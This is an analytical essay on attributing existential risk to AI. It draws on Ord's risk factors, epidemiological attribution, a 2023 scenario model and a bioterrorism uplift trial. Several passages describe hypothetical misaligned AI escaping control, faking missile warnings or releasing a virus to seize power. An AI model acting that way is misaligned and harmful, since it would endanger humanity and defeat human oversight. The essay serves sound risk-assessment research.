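# How much of other catastrophic risks to attribute to AI

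## Direct risks and risk factors

Artificial intelligence (AI) could affect the risk of a global catastrophe in two ways. An advanced AI system might cause one directly, for instance by escaping human control and taking power. AI might also make catastrophes with other immediate causes more or less likely. It could help a terrorist group build a virus, give a general a false warning of incoming missiles, or help a laboratory find a vaccine in time. These indirect effects make it hard to estimate how big a problem AI is, because estimates of pandemic risk, for example, probably already include pandemics that start with AI's help.

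Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, set out much of the vocabulary for such estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an *existential catastrophe* as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, lists the forms it could take: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an inescapable dystopia. A plague that killed a third of humanity would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. However, the philosopher Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers disagree about exactly which events count.

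*Total existential risk* is the probability that an existential catastrophe of any kind happens in a stated period. In 2020, Ord estimated it at about one in six over the next hundred years. The total includes catastrophes as different as an asteroid strike and a permanent tyranny. *Total existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, argues that all these outcomes are vastly worse than a future in which humanity flourishes, so the differences among them hardly matter and one can compare hazards by probability alone. The entry makes an exception for a catastrophe that fills the future with suffering, which could be far worse than extinction.

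People in effective altruism commonly compare problems by importance, or *scale* (how big a problem is), tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort already goes into it). In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview published by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord measured the importance of an existential risk in percentage points of total risk. He put total risk at one in six, or about 17 points, so on his numbers the scale of AI is how many of those points are attributed to it.

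### Two ways of dividing the total

The familiar way to divide total existential risk is by principal cause, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Each cause's share is its *direct risk*, the probability that the hazard itself brings about an existential catastrophe.

Ord's other division cuts across the slices. A *risk factor* is anything whose absence would lower total existential risk, whether or not it could ever destroy humanity itself. A *security factor* lowers the total; Ord's examples include education and peace between great powers. The definitions in the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* put no condition on the mechanism, so anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe qualifies, however indirectly.

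Ord's model for this was the global burden of disease studies, which he knew from earlier work on global health. Those studies count the same ill health in two ways. One is by disease, such as cancer or heart attacks. The other is by exposure, which means estimating how much ill health would be avoided if, for example, nobody smoked. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* attributes 21.4% of the world's cancer deaths in 2023 to tobacco, spread over 16 kinds of cancer. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) attributes 5.8% of all ill health to smoking. All of that harm also appears in the count by disease. The shares of different exposures overlap as well. The study's three broad groups of exposures account for 28.9%, 18.1% and 16.0% of ill health when measured separately, which adds up to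 63%, but for only 45.5% when measured together.

Epidemiologists have names for the two procedures. *The Expanding Burden of Elevated Blood Pressure in China* distinguishes *categorical attribution*, which gives the whole of an event to a single cause or group of causes, from *counterfactual analysis*, which compares the disease people have with the disease they would have at a different level of exposure. Researchers need counterfactual analysis wherever an exposure raises the rate of a disease that has other causes too. Aflatoxin, a poison that molds produce on crops, raises the rate of liver cancer, yet nobody can point to one patient's tumor and say that aflatoxin caused it, as the *Methodological Framework for World Health Organization Estimates of the Global Burden* explains. What researchers can estimate is the *attributable fraction*:

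attributable fraction = (burden at present exposure − burden at the alternative exposure) ÷ burden at present exposure

The alternative to smoking is simply that nobody smokes. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* uses the level at which risk is lowest as the alternative for exposures like cholesterol, which nobody can reduce to zero. The choice of alternative is even more open for AI, and any estimate has to start by specifying one.

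Ord's question is also about the future, whereas the usual counts of deaths are about the past. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* separates *attributable* burden, the present disease that different exposure in the past would have prevented, from *avoidable* burden, the future disease that a change of exposure could still prevent. Existential risk is all avoidable burden, and it is harder to estimate because epidemiologists can compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers, but nobody has a sample of worlds with and without great-power war. Even health estimates can change substantially between editions of the same study. According to *Instability of Global Burden of Disease Estimates of Deaths and Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, deaths attributed to environmental and occupational risks rose from 8.2 million in the 2013 edition of the burden-of-disease study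 to 13.9 million in the 2023 edition. Some of that increase may be real, but it is a reason for caution about expecting firm numbers for AI from Ord's method.

### The example of great-power war

Ord works the method through for war between great powers, meaning wars like the two world wars, with the Cold War as an instance that stayed cold. In a passage that *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes, he asks readers to start from their own estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years, and then to ask how much of it would disappear if they knew that the great powers would not fight each other in that time. His own answer is something like a tenth. Since his total is one in six:

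1/10 × 1/6 = 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points

The figure makes sense even if such a war would not kill everyone. Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues that a world free of the threat of war would cooperate better on other dangers and build fewer weapons. Part of the harm therefore comes from the threat itself, even if no war follows.

One in 60 is higher than Ord's estimate for all natural hazards combined. He thought people worried about existential risk had missed this. They tend to see an asteroid researcher as one of their own and someone working on tensions between the United States and China as an outsider, although the risk from asteroids is far below 1%. Ord offers the figure of a tenth as a judgment and says that precision is impossible, and *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* lists it among claims for which the chapter gives little or no support. Its value is in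 showing that one can put a risk factor and a hazard on the same scale.

Even so, Ord was nervous about the idea, because once indirect effects count, people can claim that nearly any good cause reduces existential risk. He feared that they would drift into broad, popular work and leave the neglected hazards alone. A similar problem arises with AI. It affects so much of life that someone could trace almost any future disaster to it in some way, but that wouldn't show how much of the risk to attribute to AI.

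### Ord's estimates of 2020

In 2020, Ord estimated the direct risks over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He got the AI figure by multiplying two guesses, a chance of about 50% that someone creates something more intelligent than humanity this century and a chance of about 20% that humanity then loses control of its future. It is unclear exactly which kinds of AI catastrophe he meant to include, which is a problem when comparing causes.

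Ord asked readers to take only the order of magnitude of his estimates seriously, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA finds even that surprisingly confident for such events. The figures are also dated. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judges that the risk from climate change is falling, but that the risk of nuclear war has risen since *The Precipice* because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

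The 1 in 60 estimate for great-power war is about 17 times the 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war because the nuclear estimate covers only the case in which nuclear war itself ends humanity's prospects. Most of the great-power war estimate presumably comes from other hazards that such a war could lead to, such as a bioweapons program or a reckless race to build advanced AI. The estimates for pandemics and AI therefore already include that risk.

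How much a risk factor adds to the total risk depends heavily on which hazards it affects. Ord, for example, put climate change at about 1 in 1,000 as a direct risk and, very roughly, between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor. He thought the strain it puts on governments might raise the biggest risks, such as engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. For pandemics, which he put at 1 in 30, that would add a third of a percentage point. The same proportional increase in the risk from nuclear war would add a hundredth of a point. Ord was wary of scenarios that require two separate disasters to coincide, since two independent events with a 1 in 100 chance each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening together. Such scenarios add much to the total only if the two disasters are strongly linked.

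### AI in three roles

One thing can fall under several of these definitions at once. AI is a hazard because an AI system could seize control of the future, which is the scenario Ord concentrates on. It is also a risk factor. MichaelA distinguishes several kinds of AI catastrophe, including one in which systems create danger as a by-product of their intended function, for example by destabilizing nuclear strategy. If that led to a catastrophe in which people were killed by nuclear weapons, classifying it by principal cause would put it under nuclear war. AI is a security factor to the extent that it helps people detect a new disease early or develop a vaccine faster. The same system can have more than one of these roles, since a model that is good at biology may be useful to both attackers and defenders.

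Ord gave one figure for AI in his 2020 table, 1 in 10. He gave no figure for AI as a risk factor or a security factor, although he offered one of that kind for great-power war.

AI's share of catastrophic risk doesn't show whether the world is better off with AI, because it leaves out some of AI's benefits. The EA Forum entry on total existential risk notes, following Ord, that AI could bring humanity closer to realizing its potential as well as endanger it. A measure that includes only the probability of catastrophe penalizes such a technology, because it counts the danger but not how good the future would be if things went well.

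### Is there really a difference?

*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum post that uses "x-risk" as shorthand for existential risk, argues that the distinction does not amount to much. Suppose that Y is a risk factor for X because X is likelier given Y. In symbols:

Pr(X | Y) > Pr(X)

By the definition of conditional probability, the left side equals Pr(X and Y) ÷ Pr(Y). Multiply both sides by Pr(Y) and the inequality becomes Pr(X and Y) > Pr(X) × Pr(Y). This treats X and Y exactly alike, so dividing by Pr(X) gives:

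Pr(Y | X) > Pr(Y)

If war makes an engineered pandemic more likely, then an engineered pandemic makes war more likely, and each is a risk factor for the other. The post also describes a puzzling case in which a pandemic devastates humanity and a war then permanently destroys civilization. People usually call pandemics the risk and war the risk factor, but in this case the war comes last.

The algebra is correct, but it describes what an observer can infer about one event from another, while Ord's question is about what would happen if somebody changed something. A reply to the post draws on Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, and explains causation by the difference between the thing one manipulates and the thing that responds. In its example, Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration is an equation with no causal direction, but pushing a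 sofa causes it to move.

The same goes for war and pandemics. If historians in 2100 learn only that somebody released an engineered virus, they should think it more likely that there was a great-power war, since states at war have the strongest motive to build such viruses. But vaccines that made engineered viruses harmless would do little to keep the great powers from fighting, whereas a lasting peace would remove much of the motive for building them. Pearl writes "do" for such interventions. The effect of removing war on pandemic risk is the difference between Pr(pandemic) and Pr(pandemic | do(no war)), and the effect of removing pandemics on the risk of war is the difference between Pr(war) and Pr(war | do(no pandemic)). Influence can run both ways, since a pandemic might also push rivals toward war, but no rule of probability makes the two effects equal, and one of them can be zero.

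Ord makes the same distinction when he explains why he now thinks climate change is less dangerous. People cut emissions below what they would have been, which lowered the risk itself. Researchers also found evidence that temperatures respond less to emissions than they had feared, which lowered the estimate of a risk that had been smaller all along.

The puzzle about sequence is a problem for categorical attribution, which has to assign the catastrophe to either the pandemic or the war. Counterfactual analysis can give each full credit if the catastrophe needed both, because removing either would have prevented it. This is one reason why contributions need not add up to the total. The post is also right that the labels are not exclusive, and the reply is consistent with this because it ties them to the task at hand. Somebody who works on biosecurity policy will treat great-power conflict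 as an outside factor, and somebody trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan will treat bioterrorism as one. A biosecurity analyst will also treat AI as an outside influence on the risk of a pandemic, while an AI analyst may count the same pandemic as part of the risk from AI. Either approach can be sensible, but adding the two figures together and treating the sum as the total risk is *double counting*.

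## Setting up the estimate

To avoid double counting, analysts need a shared list that includes each catastrophe only once. They also need to agree on which world to compare with the expected one. Both choices can greatly change the estimate.

### Putting each catastrophe in one category

On a list that is fit for counting, every existential catastrophe belongs somewhere and none belongs in two places. A short version might read:

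- direct AI catastrophes, in which an AI system beyond human control ends humanity's prospects
- pandemics, natural or engineered
- nuclear war
- permanent tyranny set up by people
- everything else, from asteroids to hazards that nobody has thought of yet

The last entry is there to make the list complete.

Most published lists serve other purposes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews many of them and finds the choice of categories fairly subjective. The paper covers six commonly discussed risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. These categories overlap if judged only by their names, since an AI system that escaped control and spread a virus would fit under both weapons and sudden loss of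 control. Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm was intended and whether a human or an AI caused it. These limit the weapons category to people who deliberately misuse a capable model, which excludes the escaped system.

Chin splits each risk further into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of the weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. AI analysts tend to name the catastrophe after the hazard, while biosecurity analysts tend to name it after the event. Chin concedes that choosing which of several sources of risk to call the hazard is somewhat subjective.

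The list therefore needs a rule for mixed cases, in which AI and something else both play a part. This one is workable:

1. If the catastrophe came about because an AI system was pursuing aims that the people responsible for it did not want, count it as direct AI risk, whatever weapon the system used.
2. Otherwise, count it under the hazard that put recovery out of reach. Anything AI did to make that hazard likelier or more severe is *amplification*.

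If a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, has a laboratory make a virus and releases it to get rid of human opposition, the rule counts the resulting pandemic as direct AI risk. This is because a system with that aim and ability would look for another weapon if somebody blocked its access to viruses, so most of the danger comes from the system itself. But good vaccines might defeat the attempt, and the system might not get a second chance. Work on vaccines therefore lowers direct AI risk a little, and an estimate of what biosecurity achieves should include that reduction.

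Suppose an early-warning program mistakes a harmless rocket for an attack, a commander believes the warning and launches, and the resulting war permanently destroys civilization. The program malfunctioned but had no aim of its own, so under the rule this counts as nuclear war, with AI's part classed as amplification. The same is true if the program had the authority to launch missiles without a commander, because that would still be a malfunction. But if a misaligned system faked the warning to start a war that would help it gain power, the case counts as direct AI risk, even though the harm is the same.

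The attribution then depends entirely on the AI system's aim, which investigators might never establish after a real disaster. An estimator can stipulate the aim, because the cases are imaginary. Some cases will still fall in between, such as a system that exaggerates threats because its training rewarded it for holding its users' attention. Any decision about those cases is somewhat arbitrary, but it matters that everyone who uses the list makes the same one.

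*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* describes a pandemic that devastates humanity before a war destroys civilization. The rule also settles this case. The catastrophe is classified under war because the war made recovery impossible. This category only records where analysts counted the catastrophe, and a counterfactual analysis would still attribute the full catastrophe to the pandemic.

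Some researchers object to lists of hazards altogether. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) compare asking which disaster to fear most with the old flood myths, where one man survives because somebody tells him exactly what is coming. In a chapter of the same book, Liu, Lauta and Maas focus instead on *vulnerabilities*, the features of a society that make it easy to harm, and *exposures*, the ways in which hazards and vulnerabilities meet. Mani, Tzachor and Cole give an example in another chapter. A fairly weak volcanic eruption could do damage worldwide if it happened near the factories and transport routes on which the global economy depends, so explosive force is a poor guide to the danger. Classifying such a disaster only as volcanic would leave out the role of the transport routes.

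This is a fair complaint about using a list to explain or prevent catastrophes. But mutually exclusive categories are hard to avoid when counting them, because the probabilities of overlapping categories add up to more than the total. An analyst can still account for vulnerabilities by asking how much risk would disappear if the transport routes were less concentrated, just as Ord asks how much would disappear without great-power war.

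### A scenario model from 2023

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a May 2023 entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tries to cover all AI-related catastrophes with a list of categories that don't overlap. The model assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as an AI that can do every economically valuable mental task as well as a human professional, arrives by 2070. It divides the resulting catastrophes into those that involve losing control of an AGI system and those that don't.

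It begins with a total taken from elsewhere. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100. They gave a 46% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to a failure of AI. Multiplying the two gives about 17%. The model then divides by 65%, its probability that AGI arrives by 2070:

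17% ÷ 65% ≈ 26%

This is the estimated chance of an AI-related catastrophe, given AGI by 2070.

Next comes a tree with four forks. Competition to build AI is either intense or mild, capabilities take off fast or slowly, one system dominates or several coexist, and the systems are aligned or misaligned. That makes 16 branches, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives its share of the catastrophes. For intense competition (60%), fast takeoff (50%), a single dominant system (60%) and misalignment (70%), the share is:

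0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 12.6%

For every branch, the model has three further guesses: how often the catastrophe involves loss of control, how often humanity fails to recover if it does, and how often humanity fails to recover if it doesn't. Added up over the branches and multiplied by 26%, they give these results, which contain small rounding differences:

| | Loss of control | Other AI-related routes | Total |
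|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

Loss of control is the less common route to catastrophe in this model, but humanity fails to recover from about 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes, against about 35% of the others. These differences nearly cancel, so the existential risk splits almost evenly between the two. The essay concludes that Open Philanthropy should put more effort into preventing AI-assisted pandemics and nuclear war.

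The rule for mixed cases affects how even the split looks. If a misaligned, power-seeking AGI damages public reasoning until a full-scale nuclear war breaks out, the model counts the result as loss of control, and the rule above would also count it as direct AI risk. They differ over automated mistakes. The model defines loss of control as any situation in which people could not limit, redirect or stop what a system did, and explicitly includes rapid, unintended escalation by automated military systems. A program that launched missiles on a false warning would therefore count as loss of control in the model but as nuclear war under the rule above.

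The commander who trusts a false warning is harder to classify. The essay describes the other routes as malice or misuse involving an AI that people still control, and an honest mistake is neither. The case presumably still goes in the column for other routes, because that column covers everything not counted as loss of control.

The essay doesn't give the share of its 5.7% that comes from automated escalation. If it were a tenth, moving those cases to nuclear war would change the split from 5.7% and 6.0% to about 5.1% and 6.6%. If it were a third, the split would be 3.8% and 7.9%. The total stays at 11.7% either way. The two original figures differ by only 0.3 points, so which one is larger means little.

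The 6.0% is also not a measure of amplification. Besides pandemics and nuclear war, the routes include lasting totalitarianism, a future locked into poor values, and the slow erosion of human values under competitive pressure. Under the list above, some of these are separate catastrophes in which AI is a tool, and a gradual erosion that nobody chose is hard to classify at all. One commenter said the essay ignored cyberattacks, which suggests that its list of sources was less complete than the model required.

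A more serious problem lies in the 26% itself, because the Metaculus questions treated AI, nuclear war and biological risk as separate causes. A forecaster who imagined terrorists making a virus with AI's help could reasonably have counted that as a biological risk. To the extent that forecasters did so, the 46% that the model divides up leaves out AI-assisted pandemics. The model would then understate the indirect risk, unless the guesses about the shares happened to compensate. Dividing by 65% has the opposite effect, because it treats every AI catastrophe before 2100 as following the arrival of AGI by 2070, although weaker systems might cause some and AGI might arrive in the 2080s.

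An advantage of fixing the total first is that the modeler can raise the estimate for one kind of catastrophe only by lowering another. This makes it harder to find each scenario plausible on its own and end up with an absurd sum. The model's estimate for misaligned, power-seeking AI is less than 5%, while an earlier report by Joe Carlsmith that considered only this danger gave more than 10%. But the constraint is only as good as the total, which here rests on forecasts whose reasoning nobody recorded. The essay acknowledges this, and also that it used single figures where ranges would have shown the uncertainty.

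Figures like these are easy to compare wrongly because they can rest on different assumptions and cover different periods. Ord's 10% for AI allows for the chance that advanced AI never arrives, whereas the model's 5.7% assumes AGI. The nearest equivalent is the 20% chance of disaster that Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues if such AI does arrive, which is much further from 5.7%. The essay defines its probability of existential catastrophe over the next thousand years, although the forecasts behind it end in 2100.

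### The contribution formula

Even a perfect scenario model would not measure AI's effect on other risks, because it counts catastrophes in which AI was involved, and some of those would have happened anyway. For example, a group that could already build a virus might use a chatbot to translate a few papers. The resulting pandemic would count as AI-related even though AI made no difference. The count can also leave out catastrophes that AI helped cause. If AI-made propaganda helped defeat an arms treaty and a war followed twenty years later, few people would list the war as an AI catastrophe.

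What matters is how the probability changes. Let X be an existential catastrophe of any kind in a stated period. AI's *contribution* is:

contribution = P(X given AI as it is heading) − P(X given AI in the comparison world)

The *comparison world* is an imagined world in which AI is absent, slower or better governed. Since X includes every kind of catastrophe, the contribution does not depend on how they are sorted. Moving automated escalation from one column to another changes both columns' totals but not the difference between the worlds. The list is still needed because hardly anyone can estimate total risk all at once. People estimate it hazard by hazard, and they need to know that they have counted each catastrophe exactly once. The list also determines how much of the contribution is direct and how much is amplification.

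In the formula, "given" means setting AI to a certain state, as with Pearl's "do" operator, rather than learning that AI is in that state.

Ord's estimate for great-power war has the same form, since his 1.7 points are the difference between a total of 16.7% and the 15% that would remain without such a war. However, *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes a passage that frames the question as how much risk would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war". Knowing that would also be evidence of sensible governments, which would handle pandemics and AI better too. A reader who takes the question literally may therefore credit peace with some of the effects of good government. The answer could be smaller if the reader counts only what peace itself would change.

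Ord's question has a second ambiguity that also applies to AI. A world in which the great powers happen not to fight, but still arm in fear of each other, is different from one in which everybody knows they won't fight. Ord means his question to include the effects of that fear. Similarly, states may take risks because they expect a rival to build a powerful AI system, even if no one ever does. Some of the danger would therefore remain in a comparison world where the systems don't exist but states still expect them.

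The first term of the formula, "AI as it is heading", needs as much care as the second because it includes the laws that governments will probably pass and the precautions that companies will probably take after accidents. Two people who agree about how dangerous the technology is can still give different figures if one expects governments and companies to react more strongly.

### Four comparison worlds

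Epidemiologists usually estimate the harm from smoking by comparing the actual world with one where nobody smokes. The nearest equivalent for AI is a world with no further AI, where people keep using existing systems but nobody builds better ones. This is the broadest comparison and the natural choice for measuring the scale of AI as a problem, because it estimates how much of total existential risk depends on continued progress in AI. It is also the hardest to imagine in detail, since the money and talent would go somewhere else, perhaps into biotechnology or other weapons. Estimators have to say whether they include those changes. Hardly anyone expects to bring about such a world, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the risk people could remove.

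Someone considering a pause or a limit on computing power needs to compare the risk under faster and slower AI progress. The difference depends on how people would use the extra time, and also on when the estimate ends. If it ends in 2100 and slower progress moves a catastrophe from 2095 to 2105, the measured risk falls even though the catastrophe still happens. The estimate should therefore either cover a long period or show how much of the reduction is only postponement. Slower progress also delays any protection that AI offers, so people may face a pandemic in 2040 without a vaccine that faster progress would have provided.

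In a world with well-governed AI, the technology still exists, but people build and use it better. Comparing against this world shows how much risk good policy and safety research could remove, which makes it the closest of the four comparisons to what epidemiologists call avoidable burden. But "well-governed" can mean almost anything, so the estimate is meaningless unless it lists the safeguards it assumes. AI's contribution will be large if the term means that no AI system ever escapes control and no terrorist ever gets help from one, because all the harm then counts as avoidable, and small if it means modest testing rules that some countries ignore.

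Most people who make decisions about AI have a much smaller choice, such as whether to fund one more research team or pass one more rule. For them, the right comparison is between today's risk and the risk after one more unit of effort. The difference will usually be a tiny fraction of a percentage point. It cannot be scaled up to give AI's whole contribution, because the first precautions may be much more effective than later ones, or may do nothing until enough of them are in place.

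The ranking of causes can depend on which of these worlds is used for comparison. If a technology adds a great deal of risk that nobody can prevent, its contribution is large compared with a world without it but small compared with a well-governed world. Any figure for AI's contribution should therefore come with its comparison world.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and real estimates would need evidence about each hazard. In this example, there are only three hazards, the period is a century, and existing AI has no effect on risk.

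Direct AI risk is 6%. Pandemic risk would be 2% without further AI. Misuse of AI adds 1.5 percentage points, and AI-based defenses remove 0.5, for a total of 3%. Nuclear risk would be 0.6% without further AI. AI adds 0.5 points, for instance through false warnings, and removes 0.1, perhaps through better monitoring of treaties, for a total of 1%.

If the three are independent, humanity gets through the century only by escaping each of them, so the total risk is:

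1 − (0.94 × 0.97 × 0.99) = 9.73%

The three risks add up to 10%, slightly more than the total. Each figure is the chance that the hazard would cause an existential catastrophe if no other hazard did so first. In a few possible futures, two of the hazards would have struck, and the exclusive list counts each such future only once. The total assumes that the hazards are independent. If several hazards tended to occur in the same futures, perhaps because a great war made all of them more likely, the overlap would be larger and the total lower. With these figures, the total could range from 6%, if the smaller risks arose only in futures where AI would have caused an existential catastrophe anyway, to 10%, if no two hazards ever coincided.

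In the world with no further AI, direct AI risk is zero and the other two return to 2% and 0.6%:

1 − (0.98 × 0.994) = 2.59%

AI's contribution is then 9.73 − 2.59 = 7.14 points. This is a *net* effect, the risk AI adds minus the risk it removes. The attributable fraction, a measure epidemiologists use for smoking, is 7.14 ÷ 9.73, or about 73%.

A *gross* effect counts only the ways AI raises risk. To find it, imagine a world that keeps AI's protective effects and nothing else. Pandemic risk is 2% minus 0.5 points, or 1.5%, nuclear risk is 0.5%, and direct AI risk is zero:

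1 − (0.985 × 0.995) = 1.99%

Compared with this world, AI's contribution is 7.74 points. The extra 0.6 points represent the protection that would disappear along with the harm if AI stopped advancing.

These invented figures cover both worlds and two other cases for comparison. In the first case, governance halves every harmful effect of AI and leaves the protective effects unchanged. In the second, a single safety project lowers direct AI risk by a tenth of a point.

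| World | Direct AI risk | Pandemic risk | Nuclear risk | Total risk | AI's contribution against this world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as it is heading | 6% | 3% | 1% | 9.73% | – |
| No further AI | 0% | 2% | 0.6% | 2.59% | 7.14 points |
| Only AI's protective effects | 0% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.99% | 7.74 points |
| Governance halves AI's harmful effects | 3% | 2.25% | 0.75% | 5.89% | 3.84 points |
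| One safety project | 5.9% | 3% | 1% | 9.64% | 0.10 points |

The facts about AI are the same in every row, but its contribution ranges from 0.1 to nearly 8 points. The table leaves out slower AI because the example has no dates, so we cannot tell how much of the risk would only be delayed until the next century.

The net figure is the right one for judging whether the world would be safer without further AI. The gross figure is better for estimating how much harm there is to prevent, since preventing misuse doesn't require giving up the vaccines AI helps develop. If AI added one percentage point to pandemic risk and also removed one, its net effect would be zero, but there would still be a full point of added risk to prevent.

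In the example, governance could also reduce risk by at most the gross figure, and real governance would probably achieve less. The knowledge that helps a model design a vaccine may also help it design a virus, so rules that block misuse can block some defensive work. If stopping all misuse also removed half of AI's protection against pandemics, pandemic risk would be 1.75%, compared with 1.5% if no protection were lost.

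## How much AI changes the risk from biological weapons

An attack with a biological weapon requires someone who wants to cause mass harm and can make a pathogen. They must then release it without being stopped, and the outbreak must spread. To destroy humanity's long-term potential, the outbreak would have to do far more lasting damage than any pandemic on record. AI can change the probability of most of these steps, so it helps to estimate each one separately. This pathway excludes pathogens that a misaligned AI releases for its own ends, which count as direct AI risk under the rule for mixed cases.

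### From intention to outbreak

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through the steps for "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organization. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His model multiplies five numbers:

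annual chance of an epidemic = people with the means × share who could make a virus in a laboratory × share who would also succeed outside one × share who would try in a given year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic

He makes the estimate twice, once for the world of 2025 and once for a world with a hypothetical AI system that has no safeguards. The system raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges would call satisfactory. In this table, the arrows run from the estimate without the system to the estimate with it:

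| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside one | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Resulting annual chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

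The bottom row is the product of the rows above it and Righetti's 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic. (The third row must be the share who succeed to fit his derivation and totals, although his summary tables label it as the share who would be stopped.) The groups' combined risk rises from 0.16% to 1.14% a year. Righetti's own simulations, which draw each number from a range, give 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% (90% interval 0.15% to about 13%).

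In this model, AI increases the number of capable people elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but it increases the risk only sevenfold. This is because about three quarters of the risk in 2025 comes from the biology PhDs, and the AI system only doubles their success rate. With the system, most of the risk comes from the graduates.

A large part of the increase also depends on an assumption about motives. Righetti assumes that graduates and others become twice as likely to try once they know they might succeed. If their willingness stayed the same, the total with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.14%. There is little evidence about willingness, with or without AI. Righetti uses 0.03 attempts a year per million graduates, which lies between a rate of about 0.01 based on past terrorism and one of about 0.1 based on attempts to assassinate US presidents.

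Six subject experts and five *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% a year without the AI system and 0.6% with it. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. Because the model leaves out states and larger groups, Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from such AI systems.

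### A trial with 153 novices

The share of people who could make a virus in a laboratory is the easiest number in this model for researchers to test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. LLM stands for large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors.

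The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They had a stocked laboratory and were told the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

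The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, a difference close to statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

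After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes AI lowering the chance of success, not changing it, and more than doubling it. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

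The trial was too small for success rates as low as 5.2% and 6.6% to show that the models were no help. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that if AI had truly doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The interval for the main outcome extends to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, which is by coincidence the same limit as in the later analysis. Applied to that group's 6.6%, this would give a rate of about 17%, an improvement of more than ten points. So even on its own simpler tasks, the trial does not quite rule out an improvement as large as the one in Righetti's scenario.

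The trial makes a large effect from the models of mid-2025 unlikely. Its estimates can also be entered directly into Righetti's table. If AI multiplies the laboratory success of graduates and other non-specialists by 1.42 and changes nothing else, the annual risk rises from 0.16% to 0.18%. A multiplier of 2.62 raises it to 0.23%. Doubling the success of biology PhDs alone would raise the risk from 0.16% to 0.28%, but the trial included nobody with comparable training.

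The trial's conditions were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since the models and people's skill at using them keep improving.

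### Is knowledge or skill the bottleneck?

AI models already do very well on written tests of biology. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack this kind of information, models like o3 have already removed much of the barrier. But many biologists think the difficulty is *tacit knowledge*, the hands-on skills people learn from practice and mentors. In that case, novices would still fail even if a model gave them perfect answers.

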